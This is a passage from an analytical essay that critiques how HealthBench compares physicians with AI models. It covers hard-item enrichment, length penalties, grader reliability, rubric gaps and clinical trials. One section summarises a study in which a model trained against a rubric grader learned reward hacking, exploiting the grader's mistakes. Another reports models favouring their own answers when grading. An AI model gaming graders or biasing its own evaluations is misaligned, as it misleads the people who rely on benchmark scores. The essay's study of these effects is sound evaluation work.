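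Choosing a category for a mammogram is still very different from editing a paragraph of advice. The drafts in HealthBench are also more likely to be incomplete than plainly wrong, which may be harder for a reviewer to fix. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. People can therefore be very good at correcting a machine's draft, but the review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. Completeness is the largest category in HealthBench's rubrics, so overlooked omissions would hurt an answer's score.

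Anchoring can explain the change between 2024 and 2025 only if it also became stronger as the drafts improved. That is plausible, since readers are less suspicious of a well-written draft than a clumsy one. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident text makes clinicians more likely to defer.

There is also evidence that clinicians keep their independence in real work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with patients' visits to specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which notes came from physicians who had PreA's help, and it did little better than chance. The physicians apparently didn't copy what the chatbot wrote. But they were writing notes about patients in front of them, and had no draft reply to edit.

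Clinicians who get AI-drafted replies often reject or edit them. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time between October 2023 and August 2024. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that clinicians in real-world pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts. In a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, the AI drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*.

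These clinicians were clearly willing to disagree with a draft, but their edits may not have raised a rubric score. The studies mostly measured how much clinicians changed, not whether the reply got better, and shortening a long draft can remove points. The clinicians also had information the model lacked about the patient, the last appointment and what their own clinic could offer, which gave them specific reasons to object. A physician editing a HealthBench draft has only the conversation that the model was given.

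## Do the chosen questions represent what physicians are good at?

HealthBench tests a single written reply to a text conversation, and writing such replies is only a small part of most physicians' work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI notes as an important limitation that doctors don't typically write chat-style answers to medical questions. Even physicians with plenty of time and motivation could do worse than a model at this task and still be better at most of the others in their job.

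The choice of conversations also matters because OpenAI picked difficult ones, and questions that are difficult for a model aren't always difficult for a physician.

### What a single reply leaves out

If the parent took the toddler with the three-day fever to a clinic, a physician would look at the child, listen to the chest, check the ears and neck, and open the record to see which vaccinations are missing. If nothing seemed wrong, the physician might send the family home and ask them to come back in two days if the fever persisted. In HealthBench, the physician can do none of this. A physician who could tell in person within a minute that the child is not seriously ill has to write a list of warning signs for the parent to check instead.

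The test therefore can't measure how well a physician examines a patient, finds the one relevant result in a long record, or changes a treatment that isn't working. It measures history-taking only in part. A reply can earn points for asking a good question, but nobody answers, so the physician can't use the answer or choose the next question. The rubric also scores only the text, so the test doesn't measure whether a patient gets better or worse.

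In 115 of the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional, the user sends a follow-up message, according to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026). The physician or model still writes only the last reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their own company's medical assistant and found that it scored 61.0 when it received only the user's last message and 66.0 when it received the whole conversation. If a few earlier messages in about a fifth of the conversations can add 5 points to the overall score, a patient's full record could presumably add more. Neither physicians nor models receive that record in the test, although finding and using such information is a large part of a physician's skill.

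Models have some trouble with the part of history-taking that the test can measure. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models on five medical benchmarks, sorted HealthBench Professional's criteria into eight types. Gathering and clarifying information was the weakest type for seven of the ten highest-ranked models. But physicians might not have done better in writing, since in OpenAI's June 2026 comparison they more often failed to ask clarifying questions than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

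People who type a health question into ChatGPT get a written reply, so HealthBench is a reasonable test of that service. It is a much weaker basis for conclusions about what physicians know.

### How choosing hard questions changes the comparison

Over-representing hard items in a test is called enrichment. It makes the test more useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but it can distort comparisons. The 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional come from a pool of 15,079, according to Cruz and Rey-Blanco. OpenAI over-represented hard conversations by a factor of 3.5, and OpenAI says in its April 2026 announcement that these were the ones most difficult "for our models". About a third of the examples came from red teaming, in which physicians looked for problems in OpenAI's models.

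A small invented example shows the effect. A model and a physician answer the same four conversations, and both average 50 points.

| Conversation | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 40 |
| **Average of all four** | **50** | **50** |
| **Average of C and D only** | **30** | **50** |

If the developer keeps only the two conversations on which the model did worst, the model's average falls to 30. The physician's average stays at 50, because this physician does equally well on the model's strong and weak conversations. The physician now appears 20 points better than the model, although neither of them has changed.

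OpenAI over-represented hard conversations but kept the others. If the factor of 3.5 means that conversations like C and D appear 3.5 times as often as those like A and B, the model averages 38.9 and the physician still averages 50. The physician's 11-point lead would then come entirely from the selection of conversations.

In practice, some questions are hard for everyone, so the physician's average would probably fall too. Suppose that selection lowers the model's average by $d$ points, that both sets of scores vary equally across conversations, and that they have a linear relationship with correlation $\rho$. The physician's average then falls by $\rho d$, and selection creates a gap of

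$$d - \rho d = (1-\rho)\,d$$

in the physician's favour. With the 11-point fall above and a correlation of 0.5, the physician would gain an undeserved lead of about 5.5 points. The gap disappears only if the two find exactly the same conversations hard.

Enrichment for hard conversations therefore probably helped the physicians in HealthBench Professional. They scored about 4 points below GPT-5.4, and might have been further behind on ordinary conversations. Enrichment could instead have hurt the physicians if the hard conversations lowered their scores more than the models', for instance by depending on obscure facts. But that would need to be shown, and on the information available, the choice of hard questions is a poor explanation for the physicians' lower score.

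The bias may be smaller than the example suggests, because a model can also do badly by chance. If OpenAI judged difficulty from a single answer, some conversations looked hard only because that answer was unusually poor, and the same model would do better on a second attempt. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, in which part of the top model's score on a leaderboard is due to luck. It estimates the model's real performance by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. OpenAI could similarly score models and physicians on a random sample of the original pool. It could also weight each over-represented conversation by 1/3.5, which would bring the model's average in the example back to 50.

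Enrichment with hard conversations also affects comparisons among models. Other companies' models share only some of the weaknesses of OpenAI's, so their scores should fall less. GPT-5.4's one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 may therefore understate the difference on ordinary questions. The score falls most for the model that OpenAI used to find the hard conversations, which makes its successor look like a bigger improvement than it is. OpenAI didn't name that model in its announcement.

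*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, checked for this kind of bias. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer, so here selection might have helped those families. The check compared a version of Claude used in both the filtering and the final test with other Claude models, to see whether it scored higher. *JMedEthicBench* attributes the filtering families' high scores mainly to the strength of the Claude and GPT models, not to the filter. Anyone could run a similar check on HealthBench Professional if OpenAI named the models it used.

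The same issue could affect the 2025 result, because OpenAI also selected the original HealthBench conversations for difficulty. Fierce Healthcare doesn't report for whom they were difficult. Suppose OpenAI had used its 2024 models to choose them. In the example, the older model would score 30 on conversations C and D. A newer model with the same overall average, but weaknesses on other conversations, would score 50 on them. Physicians would find much more to fix in the older model's drafts than in the newer model's, even though the newer model was no better overall.

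Selection could therefore have exaggerated the physicians' contribution in 2024, and with it the change between the two rounds. Testing another company's 2024 models would be one way to check. If they did better relative to OpenAI's 2024 models on HealthBench than on other medical tests, selection would be a likely reason.

### Does skill at written replies carry over to clinical work?

One way to find out is to give models tasks that are closer to a physician's job. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) contains 100 such tasks, built from real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice. The model works in a simulated hospital record system containing a patient's altered but realistic data. It has to find the relevant results, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 actions on average. There are between six and seven checkpoints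 per task, and the model must pass all of them to complete the task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied with the physicians on HealthBench Professional, completed only 6% of these tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 28%, though it scored only about 4 points higher than Gemini on the written replies. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46%, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 28%.

Some of the failures can't show up in a written reply. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed a checkpoint that required an action, it had usually written the right order in its note but never placed it. In a chat reply, writing the recommendation is enough. Other failures resemble those seen in HealthBench. The two models rarely reached the wrong conclusion, but they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

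The low completion rates are partly due to strict scoring. GPT-6 Astra completed only 46% of the tasks but passed about 87% of the checkpoints, as calculated from the failure rates *InclusionMed* gives for each checkpoint type. Liu and colleagues' main results don't include physicians' scores, and a busy physician might miss checkpoints too, so these figures don't show that physicians are better at this work.

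They do allow a comparison of the two kinds of skill. *InclusionMed* tested the same models on both benchmarks. The table lists the ten models with the highest overall scores and, for HealthBench Professional, gives their results on the internal medicine questions.

| Model | Written replies, internal medicine | PhysicianBench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.8 | 40% |
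| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.6 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 62% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.8 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.6 | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.3 | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 51.8 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49.5 | 55% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 41.4 | 53% |

The two OpenAI models wrote the best replies but came seventh and ninth on the record-based tasks. Qwen3.8 Max wrote the worst replies but completed more tasks than either of them. Each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the rank correlation between the columns is almost zero.

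That makes the two skills look more separate than they are, because of another selection effect. These ten models were selected for scoring well on an index that includes both benchmarks, so a model that was weak on one had to be strong on the other tests. *InclusionMed* also gives all 22 models two broader scores. One combines HealthBench Professional with a test of diagnosis, and the other combines PhysicianBench with two further tests in which models carry out tasks. The rank correlation between those scores is about 0.65, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Models that are better at answering medical questions evidently tend to be better at medical tasks, but the correlation is weak enough to allow many exceptions.

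The original HealthBench, which OpenAI used for the 2025 comparison, is less informative. *InclusionMed* left it out of the index because eight models, from flagships to much smaller ones, scored so close together that the test barely distinguished them. On the combined score for carrying out tasks, the same eight models scored from 8.9 to 44.7.

None of these tests involves a real patient, but *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) does. In that study, 100 adults chatted with AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. The patients then saw a physician or nurse practitioner as usual, in person or by video. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's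 chart, and three clinicians rated AMIE's and the providers' diagnoses and treatment plans without knowing whose they were.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the providers in the overall quality of the diagnoses, or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe. But they judged the providers' plans more practical and more cost-effective. These qualities depend on knowing the patient and the clinic, and a HealthBench conversation contains little about either.

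The study gives less support to the idea that physicians would diagnose better than AI if they could see the patient. The providers saw their patients and still did about as well as AMIE, which had only a text chat. However, they had received AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, which may partly explain the similar results. The cases were also relatively straightforward, since each patient had a single complaint and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. A fairer test of diagnosis would withhold the transcript from half of the providers.

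## Does the scoring favour the models of the company that built it?

OpenAI commissioned HealthBench's rubrics, chose the grader, ran the physician comparison and sells the models that did well in it. That is reason enough to check the scoring. But the scoring could put physicians at a disadvantage even if OpenAI had nothing to gain, because rubrics tend to favour long answers and often give no credit for removing a false statement.

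An independent grader would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would apply the same rubrics, so neither of these problems would go away.

### OpenAI's stake in the result

OpenAI could have influenced the result without changing any grades, because it selected the physicians, gave them their instructions and decided which results to publish. Its June 2026 physician panel has the same weakness. OpenAI ran those tests in-house and hasn't published the results for outside review, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* points out.

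The most detailed criticism comes from a referee for the journal Nature Medicine, who reviewed a study that used GPT-4.1 to grade answers to HealthBench questions, including answers by GPT-5. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, the referee calls this "epistemic circularity", because OpenAI had designed the test, supplied the grader and trained one of the top models. The referee argues that even if GPT-5 had never seen the test questions, it would have an advantage on subjective qualities such as communication and the handling of uncertainty. A second referee thought it highly likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench to develop its later models, but neither referee offered direct evidence.

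The April 2025 models could have had this kind of advantage too, if the physicians' earlier work for OpenAI had shaped the models' training.

OpenAI's published scores don't suggest strong favouritism towards its own products. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by only one point, and OpenAI's September 2026 table has Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Claude and GPT models both write long, structured chat replies, so comparing them can't show whether the scoring favours that style over a physician's.

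### Does GPT-4.1 grade fairly?

OpenAI tested the grader by comparing its yes/no decisions with physicians' decisions on the same criteria. The measure was macro-F1, which is stricter than the percentage of matching decisions. For each of the two possible decisions, "met" and "not met", it combines precision $P$ (how often the grader is right when it makes that decision) and recall $R$ (how many of the physicians' decisions of that kind it reproduces):

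$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for "met" and "not met". Suppose physicians consider 80 of 100 criteria met, and a grader marks all 100 as met. It agrees with the physicians 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Researchers at Northwestern University repeated the test for *Does the Citation Matter?*, using a random sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, and got 0.707. The physicians agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.681. This result supports OpenAI's claim about its grader, and replacing GPT-4.1 with a single physician probably wouldn't make the grades more reliable.

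Still, a score of about 0.7 leaves plenty of disagreement. If the grader's mistakes are random, they mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but a tendency to favour one kind of writer doesn't cancel out however many answers it grades. The answers in the agreement test came from models, so GPT-4.1 could agree well with physicians about those and still be too strict with answers that physicians wrote.

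GPT-4.1 also graded its own answers in the 2025 comparison. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether 12 models favour their own answers when grading with a rubric. On HealthBench, they treated the majority vote of five models from different families as the correct decision and counted how often each grader wrongly marked a criterion as met. They then divided each grader's error rate on its own answers by its rate on the answers of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

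| Grader | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 |

GPT-5 made this mistake about 50% more often when grading its own answers, and gave itself a score about 4 points higher than a group of graders did. Across all the models, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable to it than criteria about accuracy.

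Pombal and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1. Their results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B are weak evidence about it, since only GPT-5 showed the bias. If GPT-4.1 favoured its own answers by 4 points, the bias could hide a small improvement by physicians. But physicians who kept most of a GPT-4.1 draft would also keep most of the wording that GPT-4.1 would favour. The bias would lower scores more for physicians who rewrote the draft or never saw one.

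Self-preference is also unlikely to explain the whole change between 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote only some of the newer drafts, and o3 wrote the rest. GPT-4.1 might favour o3 because the two are related, but then it might also have favoured OpenAI's 2024 models.

A model rewarded by a grader during training can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. When the model began to receive credit for a criterion, they had three stronger models check whether the answer met it. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of these new credits. By the end, all three rejected 65%. The grader's most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

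The share stayed between 15% and 21% with a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 or GPT-4.1 in a way that caused this problem, but such training would give models an advantage over physicians, who have never had the chance to learn what a grader tends to reward.

Inspect Evals lets outsiders choose the grader and test how well it agrees with physicians. Its default grader is GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues found to be much less accurate than the best alternatives. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority vote of the three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, compared with 93% for GPT-5. An independent check would therefore be better run with a different grader.

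### How much does length matter?

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this and adds that developers can use long answers to raise scores without making them any more useful. OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, keeps its score, while longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them:

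$$s_{\text{adj}} = s - p \cdot \frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score out of 100, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters, and $p$ is the penalty for every 500 extra characters. The penalty is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on the Hard subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on another medical model, applies the same procedure to each answer separately, with the same constants as OpenAI for Hard and Professional.

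In a hypothetical example, a HealthBench question gets two answers. One is a brief reply of 800 characters, such as a physician might write, and the other is a detailed one of 3,500.

| | Brief answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 800 | 3,500 |
| Rubric score | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Length adjustment | +7.2 | −9.0 |
| Adjusted score | 52.2 | 46.0 |

The adjustment moves the detailed answer from 10 points ahead to 6 points behind. The answer would need an initial lead of more than 16 points to stay ahead.

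Differences of this size occur in practice. KMed-31B's answers on the Hard subset averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2. Reversing the formula gives unadjusted scores of nearly 42 for KMed-31B and about 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment turned a narrow lead into a 16-point deficit. It also changes the order of two of OpenAI's own models. On the full HealthBench, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points without the adjustment and loses by half a point with it.

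Neither the system card nor the reports on the 2025 physician comparison include a length-adjusted version of that comparison. Anyone with the replies and their scores could easily calculate one, since the adjustment depends only on the length of each answer. A physician who cut 500 characters of padding from a draft, without losing credit on any criterion, would gain 3 points. Adding 500 characters of useful warnings would subtract 3 points, though the warnings could easily earn more than that under the rubric. The adjustment would therefore make the assisted physicians' contribution look larger if they mainly shortened the drafts, and smaller if they mainly added to them.

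The formula adds at most 12 points (four times 2.99) to an unassisted physician's HealthBench score, even for an answer with almost no text. If physicians trail the models by more than that, the lack of a brevity bonus can't account for the whole gap. The models could still lose points for length.

On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment can add at most 5.9 points to a score. It is unclear whether the physicians' score of 43.7 from April 2026 already included it. If it didn't, the adjustment could raise their score to 49.6 at most, still below Gemini 3.8 Flash's adjusted score of 52.1. But if the April scores were unadjusted, adjusting them could reverse the narrow gaps in that table. For example, if the physicians averaged 1,000 characters and GPT-5.4 averaged 3,500, the physicians would move from 4 points behind GPT-5.4 to 3 points ahead.

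Length itself may not earn points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two families of models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters. Their average scores were almost the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Among answers to the same question, though, longer ones tended to score higher. The paper's explanation is that graders reward the number of criteria an answer covers, and covering more criteria usually takes more words.

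This shows that the graders weren't simply rewarding length, but a physician who knows something and leaves it out can still lose points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models on 406 clinical scenarios, asking for concise, default or detailed answers. The median length rose from about 500 characters for concise answers to 1,900 for detailed ones with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 820 to 2,500 with Qwen3.8-Max. Both models scored higher when their answers were longer. Their medical knowledge hadn't changed, so a low score on a short answer may reflect how much the writer thought they should say.

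The adjustment doesn't fully solve this problem, because it treats every character alike. A sentence that tells a parent when to call an ambulance loses as many points as a friendly opening of the same length. The adjustment also gives developers a new target, answer length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that their assistant scored worst on HealthBench Professional when its answers were under 2,000 characters. They instructed it to cut filler but never doses, thresholds or warning signs, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. By OpenAI's formula, that reduces the length penalty by 4.7 points. The shorter answers may well be better for clinicians too, but a physician who doesn't know how the scoring works has no reason to write this way.

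### Errors that cost no points

In the earlier example, a physician deleted a false claim about antibiotics from a draft and earned no points because no criterion covered it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics miss such errors by adding errors to answers and checking whether the scores fell.

Farrow and colleagues started with answers to 500 HealthBench questions by o3, one of the two models whose drafts the physicians saw in 2025. A second model made copies of each answer, inserting one medical error into each copy and leaving the rest unchanged. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies, and advice to wait when the patient needed urgent care. Not every kind suited every answer, so the number of copies varied. Farrow and colleagues then scored each original and each altered copy separately,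 using the benchmark's own rubric and grading method.

Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, checked whether the errors mattered in 117 of the pairs. Two reviewers judged each pair, and in 80% of these judgments the error would have changed the diagnosis or the patient's care.

The most common result was a tie, as it was on HealthBench Professional and on LiveMedBench, a third medical benchmark. When the scores differed, the altered answer sometimes scored higher. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties. A perfect test would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the answers apart would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, and HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, scored close to 0.5.

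These results set limits on how often HealthBench's rubrics registered the error. If $W$, $T$ and $L$ are the shares of pairs in which the original won, tied and lost, then

$$W + \tfrac{1}{2}T = 0.599 \quad\text{and}\quad W + T + L = 1$$

so $W - L = 0.198$. Since ties were more common than wins, $T$ must be above 40% and $W$ below 40%. $W$ must also be at least 20%, because $L$ can't be negative. In other words, the original beat the version with the error in somewhere between 20% and 40% of pairs.

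If a physician received the altered answer as a draft, spotted the error and restored the original text, the score would not rise in at least 60% of cases. Wrong doses and wrong thresholds (such as the blood pressure at which to start treatment) were among the errors that rubrics detected least often, although the reviewers agreed that these errors could change a patient's care. A specialist is well placed to catch such errors. Rubrics did better with errors that their writers could anticipate, such as failing to send someone with chest pain to hospital.

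Physicians' corrections in 2025 could therefore have gone largely unrewarded. This is uncertain because the errors were artificial, and o3's own mistakes might more often concern facts that the rubrics cover. It is also unknown how many errors the physicians removed. In the simulation described earlier, most physicians failed to deal adequately with errors in AI drafts, and OpenAI's physicians may have missed errors too.

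Deleting a false statement fully undoes the error only when the error was an addition, such as an invented study. If a draft instead recommends the wrong dose and a criterion asks for the right one, a physician earns the points by correcting the number but not by deleting the sentence. For errors of this kind, deletion would probably earn even less than the study suggests.

Corrections can still affect the average score when ties are common. If the two versions differed by 10 points whenever they didn't tie, restoring the original would add about 2 points on average (0.198 × 10). If physicians corrected one such error in every draft, a comparison with 1,000 conversations could detect the gain, given the spread in scores assumed earlier, but one with 100 probably couldn't.

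The rubrics had the same gaps in both rounds, so the gaps alone can't explain why the physicians' gain disappeared, but they could if the drafts' faults had also changed. If the older drafts mostly left out things the rubrics asked for, physicians would have earned points by adding them. If the newer drafts included most of those things and mainly had small factual errors left, correcting those errors could have been just as valuable but earned almost no points.

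It is uncertain whether o3's drafts contained many such errors. Farrow and colleagues ran an automated fact-checker, which searches for evidence on each claim, on 380 of the tied HealthBench pairs. It flagged the inserted error in more than three-quarters of them. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody has checked whether those claims were wrong. If some were wrong, physicians had errors to remove that the rubrics would not have counted.

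This weakness doesn't specifically favour OpenAI. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 pairs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result, which suggests the ties come more from the rubrics than from OpenAI's choice of grader. A rubric with such gaps favours anyone whose mistakes it doesn't cover. Physicians can make such mistakes too, so the gaps favour models over physicians only if models make more of them.

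Training on rubrics could produce that difference. In a second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model with the better grader. Graders with a rubric preferred the model's new answers to its old ones, but strong models that judged without a rubric preferred the old ones. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The effect should be smaller for a model trained on HealthBench's rubrics, because they penalise bad content and the rubrics in this experiment did not.

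### What outside researchers found

The study that the Nature Medicine referee criticised went through a major revision before publication. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two AI tools for clinicians. The published version used newer models and replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader with three AI graders from different companies, which decided each criterion by majority vote. It also added a test without rubrics or AI graders, using 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's own version of GPT during routine care. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them, with three rating each one.

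The HealthBench scores below cover 500 single-message conversations and come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The clinicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File*.

| System | HealthBench score | Clinicians' rating (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | 3.24 |
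| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools on both tests, and each of the 12 clinicians ranked them higher. HealthBench therefore measures something that clinicians also value when they don't have a rubric. The clinicians' rankings are the best independent evidence in its favour, and they don't depend on an OpenAI grader.

GPT-5.2 scored almost 9 points higher than Gemini on HealthBench, but the clinicians rated Gemini slightly higher, and the differences among the three general-purpose models were not statistically significant. This would be expected if HealthBench favoured OpenAI's models, but it is far from proof, because the questions were different and a four-point scale leaves little room to separate good answers. The raters also often disagreed about individual answers, though usually by only one point. Since two of the three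 graders were other companies' models, any advantage must come mostly from the conversations and rubrics, or from GPT-5.2's training.

The researchers' HealthBench scores are not comparable with OpenAI's. GPT-5.2 scored 88 in their tests, but GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, scored only 56.9 on the full benchmark before length adjustment. The researchers evidently used an easier set of questions or calculated scores differently.

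The referee who had objected to the first version considered the panel of graders an improvement, but wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. Even those ratings compare AI systems only with one another. No physician wrote an answer or edited a draft in this study, in Northwestern's check on GPT-4.1, or in the experiment with inserted errors. All three test parts of the scoring behind the 2025 result without repeating its comparison of physicians with AI.

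## Do other studies find that experts add nothing to an AI's answer?

Mostly they do, at least on written test cases. In four trials that also scored the AI's own answers, physicians with the AI's help never did better than the AI alone, and in two of the trials they scored at least 7 points lower. But these physicians consulted an AI while working out their own answers, whereas OpenAI's physicians edited finished drafts.

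A physician who consults an AI has to ask a good question to get a good answer. If the final answer is poor, the physician may have failed to get the right information from the AI, or may have seen it and rejected it. A physician who edits a draft has the AI's whole answer from the start, and could match the AI by returning the draft unchanged.

With either design, researchers can tell whether the expert adds anything only if they also score the AI's answers alone. Many trials only compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), clinical officers (clinicians who are not physicians) at 16 facilities in Kenya treated 9,691 patients, some with an AI's help and some without. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after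 adjustment. Because the patients were real, the trial is valuable evidence on whether AI helps clinicians, but it can't show what the officers contributed because the AI never treated anyone alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) similarly compared AI-assisted care with usual care.

### Physicians who consult an AI

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, and the other half had only their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Physicians who didn't know where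 the answers came from graded them. The researchers also had GPT-4 answer each case three times on its own.

The same group ran a similar trial on management decisions, which may have no single right answer, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule or wait. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through up to five cases, and GPT-4 answered each case five times on its own.

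In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better way of working with AI would help physicians. They gave 70 new physicians a customised GPT-4 and the diagnostic cases from the first trial. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI could then summarise where they agreed and disagreed. Some physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

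The fourth trial, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), used 302 difficult cases from published reports. Twenty clinicians first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised their lists using search engines and medical references. For some cases they could also use a version of Google's AMIE. The score is the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the first ten listed.

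| Trial | Physicians without the AI | Physicians with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| *Towards accurate differential diagnosis* | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

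The trials used different scoring methods, so the figures can be compared only within a row. Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone, 87% in their results and 90% in their summary.

In the first trial, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by only an estimated 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than they did. Every surviving transcript from the GPT-4 group shows that the physician did use it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions, or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. The researchers had also refined the AI-alone prompt over several attempts, an advantage the physicians didn't have.

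Everett and colleagues' results suggest that how physicians worked with the AI was a large part of the problem. With the same cases and a customised version of the same model, physicians came much closer to the AI's score, but still fell short of it. The comparison is imperfect because the physicians were different and took part a year later, when more of them were used to AI. When physicians saw the AI's opinion second, the part of their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

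In the management trial, GPT-4 did help physicians, by an estimated 6.5 points. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), a review, suggests that the two trials' results may have differed because of the task, the available information, the scoring, or how physicians used the model. The scoring matters here because the management rubrics have some of the same weaknesses as HealthBench's. Graders gave credit for good content but didn't deduct points for mistakes, and longer answers tended to score higher. An earlier version of the management trial's paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), warned that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better just by writing more. When the researchers later adjusted for length, the estimated benefit fell to 3.7 points.

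The management trial also can't show that physicians added nothing to GPT-4. Physicians using GPT-4 scored 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. With only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, the trial could easily have missed a useful contribution from the physicians.

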